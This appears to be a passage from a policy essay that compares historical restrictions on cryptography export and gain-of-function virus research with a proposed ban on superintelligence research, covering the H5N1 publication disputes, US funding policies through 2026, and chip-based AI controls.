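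Demand for encryption grew once companies began to do business over the internet. In 1996, a panel of 20 academics, lawyers and entrepreneurs called for looser export controls in a report that Congress had requested, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. In January 2000, the government let companies export consumer products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and let people post publicly available source code online if they notified officials. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but he found little support and dropped the idea.

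The weak products kept causing harm long after the rules changed. Many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys to communicate with old browsers. In 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker between a browser and a server made them use a 512-bit RSA key. (RSA needs much longer keys than DES because there are faster ways to attack RSA than trying every key.) The attacker could break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power, and then read or alter the traffic.

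A second attack that year, Logjam, exploited export-grade versions of Diffie and Hellman's method. About 8% of the million most popular websites with secure connections were vulnerable at first. Most of those sites used the same 512-bit prime, the equivalent of 23 in the earlier example. After about a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

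A deliberate weakness can outlast the policy that created it and help people the government never meant to help. Designers of remote shut-off mechanisms for AI chips would have to plan for the same risk, since a criminal or a foreign army might learn to trigger the shut-off.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The strongest point for a ban's advocates is that AI training needs far more hardware than PGP, which ran on a home computer. Once PGP's code was out, the government had no other way to stop people from using it. A stolen or published AI training method is much less useful without chips, and officials can look for large clusters. This protection weakens as methods improve and need fewer chips, but it gives governments time they didn't have with PGP.

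Commercial demand supports the critics' argument. Governments kept their controls on cryptography while few people wanted strong encryption, and relaxed them when large industries needed it. AI already has customers in almost every industry. A ban on superintelligence could reduce opposition by leaving existing products legal, but nearly every company that trains a model would benefit from the efficient methods that a research ban would restrict.

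Encryption is also a defence, so restricting it left some people less safe. Hellman argued in 1977 that poor commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. Inman later came to share much of this concern. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter, he said that if he could decide again, he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could protect companies' secrets. Critics of a ban can make a similar case for AI that finds and repairs software flaws. The case is weaker for superintelligence, because supporters of a ban think developers would be unable to control it. On this point, the comparison with cryptography supports a limit on the most capable systems more than it supports a broad ban on publishing efficient methods.

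Advocates can also argue that the stakes are higher with superintelligence. The NSA's fear of losing access to some foreign messages didn't persuade Congress to restrict research. Legislators who believed a discovery could lead to human extinction might accept a much stricter law, and more researchers might cooperate. Hellman later regretted how he had decided to publish. He said he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right, and he recognised the danger of this after watching a documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb.

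However, partial success is less reassuring for a ban on superintelligence, because the stakes are higher. The NSA benefited whenever a foreign government used a weak product, even if others had strong ones. A ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one group used a method everyone else had agreed not to use. The delays in cryptography are therefore better evidence for a temporary ban than for a permanent one.

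The United States also wrote most of these rules for its own companies and researchers, and Europeans could legally rebuild PGP from source code printed in an American book. If China and Europe joined a ban on superintelligence, it would be harder to continue restricted work openly in another country. The ban would do less to prevent independent rediscovery, because researchers can rediscover a method without a leak or an export.

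## How governments tried to restrict gain-of-function research

Biology is another test of the fourth premise. Governments started with more control over biology research than over cryptography, because they fund much of it and can inspect the laboratories.

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other infectious agent in ways that make it cause worse disease, spread more easily or infect new species. They hope to predict how the agent might evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape, or that someone could use the published results to make a weapon.

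The term "gain-of-function" can also mean any change that gives an organism a new property, and most such changes are harmless. In 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, a senior health official, had a shouting match at a hearing over whether the United States had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) attributes the quarrel to their different definitions of the term. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only research that required special review.

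### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

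American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The panel, which the government had set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks, had no legal power over publication. In December 2011, all 23 members recommended that the journals publish the papers without certain details, which would go only to researchers who needed them. The board feared a bioterror attack. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, it also worried that publishing the details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accident more likely.

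The authors and journals agreed, although they did not have to. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* agreed on the condition that the government write a plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also announced a 60-day pause in research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They later extended the pause, and it lasted a year.

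In February, a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. Kawaoka and Fouchier supplied new data and revised their papers. The NSABB met again in March and this time voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the results could improve monitoring of wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with countries where the disease was common. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research, and doubted that monitoring systems could make much use of the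 results soon.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute had delayed Kawaoka's paper by roughly five months and Fouchier's by roughly six.

### Sharing the details with approved readers

The NSABB changed its mind partly because it would be hard to share the papers' details with only the people who needed them. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that the government had led members to believe it could do this. By March, officials were describing legal obstacles to doing so. Another member, Ken Berns, said there was no good international system for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to run one.

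Export law was one obstacle. Rules on exporting sensitive technology generally exempt research that anyone can read. Once Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to hold back details, their papers lost this exemption, according to CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*. It was therefore legally simpler to publish everything than to send the sensitive parts to a few foreign health officials.

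About five years earlier, the scholar John Steinbruner and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario, as Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* recounts. They concluded that the government would need a system for sharing such information, but nobody had built one.

Even a working system might not have kept the details secret for long. If 1,000 people received them and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. A smaller group would be less likely to leak them, but it would leave out more of the people who could use the results to prepare for a pandemic.

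Selective sharing is easier with AI models than with scientific papers, because a company can let people use a model without giving them its weights. But a training method is as hard to share selectively as the flu results were, because anyone who has read it can pass it on. A government that wanted safety researchers to study a restricted method would need to decide, before the method was discovered, who could read it and under which country's law.

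### The Dutch export licence

The American government only asked for the details to be withheld, but the Dutch government required an export licence. It saw this as the only tool it had, according to slides on the website of UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. The export rules required a licence for applied research but not for fundamental research, and Fouchier considered his work fundamental.

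Fouchier first planned to publish without an export licence, which could have brought him six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the licence on April 27, 2012. American officials had accepted full publication only a week earlier, so the licence requirement added little to the delay.

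Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the requirement for an export licence to publish its H5N1 findings. In September 2013, a district court ruled that the government was right to require a licence, which meant that similar Dutch studies would need one too, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so the lower court should never have taken the case, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). As in the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases, the courts never settled whether the government could control publication this way.

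The Dutch rule had one advantage over the American policies that followed because it applied regardless of who funded the research. But it required officials to decide whether a study was applied or fundamental. Officials enforcing MIRI's draft treaty would face a similar problem, although the treaty does the reverse by restricting general methods and leaving most applied AI research legal.

### From papers to funding

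The NSABB argued that officials should look for such risks early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready to publish. It had proposed a review system in 2007, but successive administrations had not officially responded, as *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* notes. On March 29, 2012, the White House told agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins. If a project could produce any of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible, the agency had to assess the risks and agree on a plan to reduce them. If no plan was good enough, the agency could classify the work, stop paying for it, or ask the researchers to leave details out of their papers.

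Research is easier to control at the funding stage than at publication. Applicants have to describe their plans, an agency can refuse to pay without forbidding anyone to speak, and there are no results yet to leak. Screening also seemed manageable. Holtcamp cites a study of 3,444 progress reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which initially flagged 2.9% for possible misuse. In another study, reviewers flagged 1.6% of 734 project registrations, but concluded after a closer look that none of the flagged projects could readily be used to harm the public.

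Several accidents in 2014 then drew attention to laboratory safety. Government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but that October the White House paused funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could exempt urgent work on public health or national security.

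Scientists disagreed about the pause. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks and compared the work with safer alternatives. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that nobody could accurately assess its benefits in advance, because the results are often unexpected.

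Epstein accepts that fundamental research should not normally have to prove its benefits beforehand, since failure usually wastes only money and effort. But he thinks supporters of an experiment that could start a pandemic should have to name specific benefits that outweigh the risk. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reason similarly, while their opponents mostly dispute whether the danger is comparable.

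### Four reviews in seven years

The pause ended for the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, when it adopted a permanent review process in December 2017. The pause remained in force for any agency that never set up its own process.

Under the new framework, officials outside the funding agency reviewed proposals for research that was likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They considered whether the work was ethically justifiable, whether the laboratory could do it safely and whether a less risky method could answer the same question. They also considered whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers this last criterion the most important because it rules out creating a danger that would probably never have existed otherwise.

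The same principle would be much more permissive in AI. It would allow research on a dangerous training method that someone else was likely to discover anyway, and AI developers often rediscover one another's methods within months.

In about seven years, the department reviewed four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. People who had helped write the policy were surprised that it reviewed so few. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents reported that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein suggests that either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the review process missed most of the relevant work. Researchers may also have avoided proposing projects that would need a review, in which case the policy affected more projects than the four the department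 reviewed.

Part of the difficulty was that the framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous pathogen. Some scientists objected that if they could anticipate the result, they would not need the experiment. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish a project to find out whether anyone should have started it. Both points also apply to restrictions on AI training methods.

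NIH decided that the coronavirus research in Wuhan did not fall under the pause or the later framework, but required the researchers to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. A regulator could set a similar condition on the results of AI experiments, but would depend on the researchers to measure those results and report them honestly.

### The 2025 order and its replacement

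In May 2024, the White House combined the earlier policies into a broader one, due to take effect a year later. The new policy removed exemptions for vaccine development and for monitoring natural outbreaks, but it also dropped the principle that a pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

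On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for such research in certain foreign countries and suspend support for the rest.

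The suspensions covered much more than pandemic viruses. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the more than 40 that NIH suspended, and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 awards. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. ASM (2025), a society of microbiologists, joined other organisations in warning NIH that the suspensions would hamper the development of treatments and tests. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses. The order may therefore have stopped some harmless projects while missing dangerous ones.

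The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late. It forbids federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes largely match the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but the new policy has no list of pathogens. An independent body has to review borderline projects, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

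Applicants must state in writing whether their project falls under the policy. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, which is a way to discourage false ones that takes fairly little work. The policy lets journals decide whether to review sensitive papers more strictly.

Lipsitch was less impressed this time, and thought agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. A list of pathogens is easy to apply but omits any that regulators did not foresee. Describing dangerous outcomes instead covers new cases, but leaves researchers unsure which experiments are allowed. An AI ban would involve the same tradeoff, since it could either name developers or describe what a model can do.

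Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review system are in place. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported in September that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis.

The policy also briefly covers AI. It allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation on an official list of concerns is involved. The rules for dangerous research apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to follow developments in AI and biology, but for now the policy restricts laboratory work and not most of the information.

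### Horsepox and privately funded work

All the American policies since 2012 have relied on federal money, so they don't cover research done without it, such as the recreation of horsepox, a virus that experts believed had died out in nature. Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta and Seth Lederman of Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported the work in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018. Tonix wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not considered a serious threat to people, but critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate its close relative smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century.

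Tonix paid for the research, which took place in Canada, so the American funding rules did not apply. They might not have applied to a federal grant either, because the 2012 list included smallpox but not horsepox. After two other journals rejected the paper, *PLOS ONE* referred it to a committee on research with potential for misuse, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. By then, the scientists had already described their result to a World Health Organization committee, and the press had reported it.

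The 2026 policy would deal with only part of this problem. It forbids federal funding for recreating an extinct agent if the result could seriously harm society. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also report dangerous work that somebody else pays for. Institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to follow similar rules, though ignoring them could count against future funding applications. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

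A separate American programme requires anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens, including private laboratories, to register and accept inspections, whoever funds the work. This is closer to MIRI's proposed register of chip clusters than to a funding rule, because it depends on possessing something physical.

### What the restrictions delayed or drove away

Controlling funding delayed research much more than the request for secrecy delayed the papers. The 2014 pause froze two of the projects that the department later reviewed, and they stayed frozen until at least 2018. The changes that reviewers required may also have made the work safer, though we can't know whether they prevented an accident.

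It is much harder to tell how much research moved abroad. Ron Atlas, a biologist who co-wrote an influential report on such research, pointed out that the United States can classify only American research. In 2013, leading flu researchers called for an end to their voluntary pause, arguing that some countries had already met the conditions for resuming work and others were close. This suggests work could restart in one country while others were still writing rules. But there is no good count of experiments that scientists moved to avoid American restrictions, and the horsepox team does not appear to have chosen Canada for that reason.

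Evidence that the rules discouraged legitimate research is also mostly indirect. Huxiu reported that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the 2026 policy was meant to chill all research related to infectious disease. Scientists and their professional societies are well placed to notice such effects, but they also have an interest in fewer restrictions. Suspended grants are easy to count, but it is harder to count the proposals that researchers decided not to write or the students who chose another field.

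### Levers in biology and in AI

An AI ban could not rely on public funding in the same way, because companies pay for most of the leading research. A government could attach conditions to its contracts with AI companies, but companies could decline the contracts.

Biology also had institutions and habits that AI mostly lacks. Universities already had committees to review the safety of experiments, and an international convention already banned biological weapons. In 1975, scientists had met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA research. The field of H5N1 research was so small that 39 people could pause much of it. The leading AI companies may have only a few hundred critical researchers, by MIRI's estimate, but they work for competing companies, which could face an antitrust lawsuit if they agreed to pause.

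Separating dangerous work from the rest would probably be harder in AI too. A virologist can usually study a disease without making its virus spread more easily, but much ordinary AI research aims to make models more capable or cheaper to train. A restriction on efficient training methods would therefore affect a much larger share of the field than the 2.9% that reviewers flagged at NIH. If 20,000 AI papers came out a year, officials would have to examine far more than 580 of them closely.

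Governments can control AI development through chips, which partly makes up for this. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would approve the larger legal training runs in advance, much as a funder approves a research proposal. The rule would apply to private companies as well as universities, but it would do less to stop people from discovering new methods, which often takes only small experiments.

In biology, the most important controls come before an experiment, because an escaped virus copies itself and spreads without further equipment. Anyone using a published training method still needs chips, so a government can also intervene after publication.

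The American government took almost fifteen months to replace its gain-of-function policy after Trump's order. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall almost fourfold in that time. A ban that left its compute thresholds unchanged for that long would end up permitting AI systems that would have needed almost four times the permitted compute at the start.
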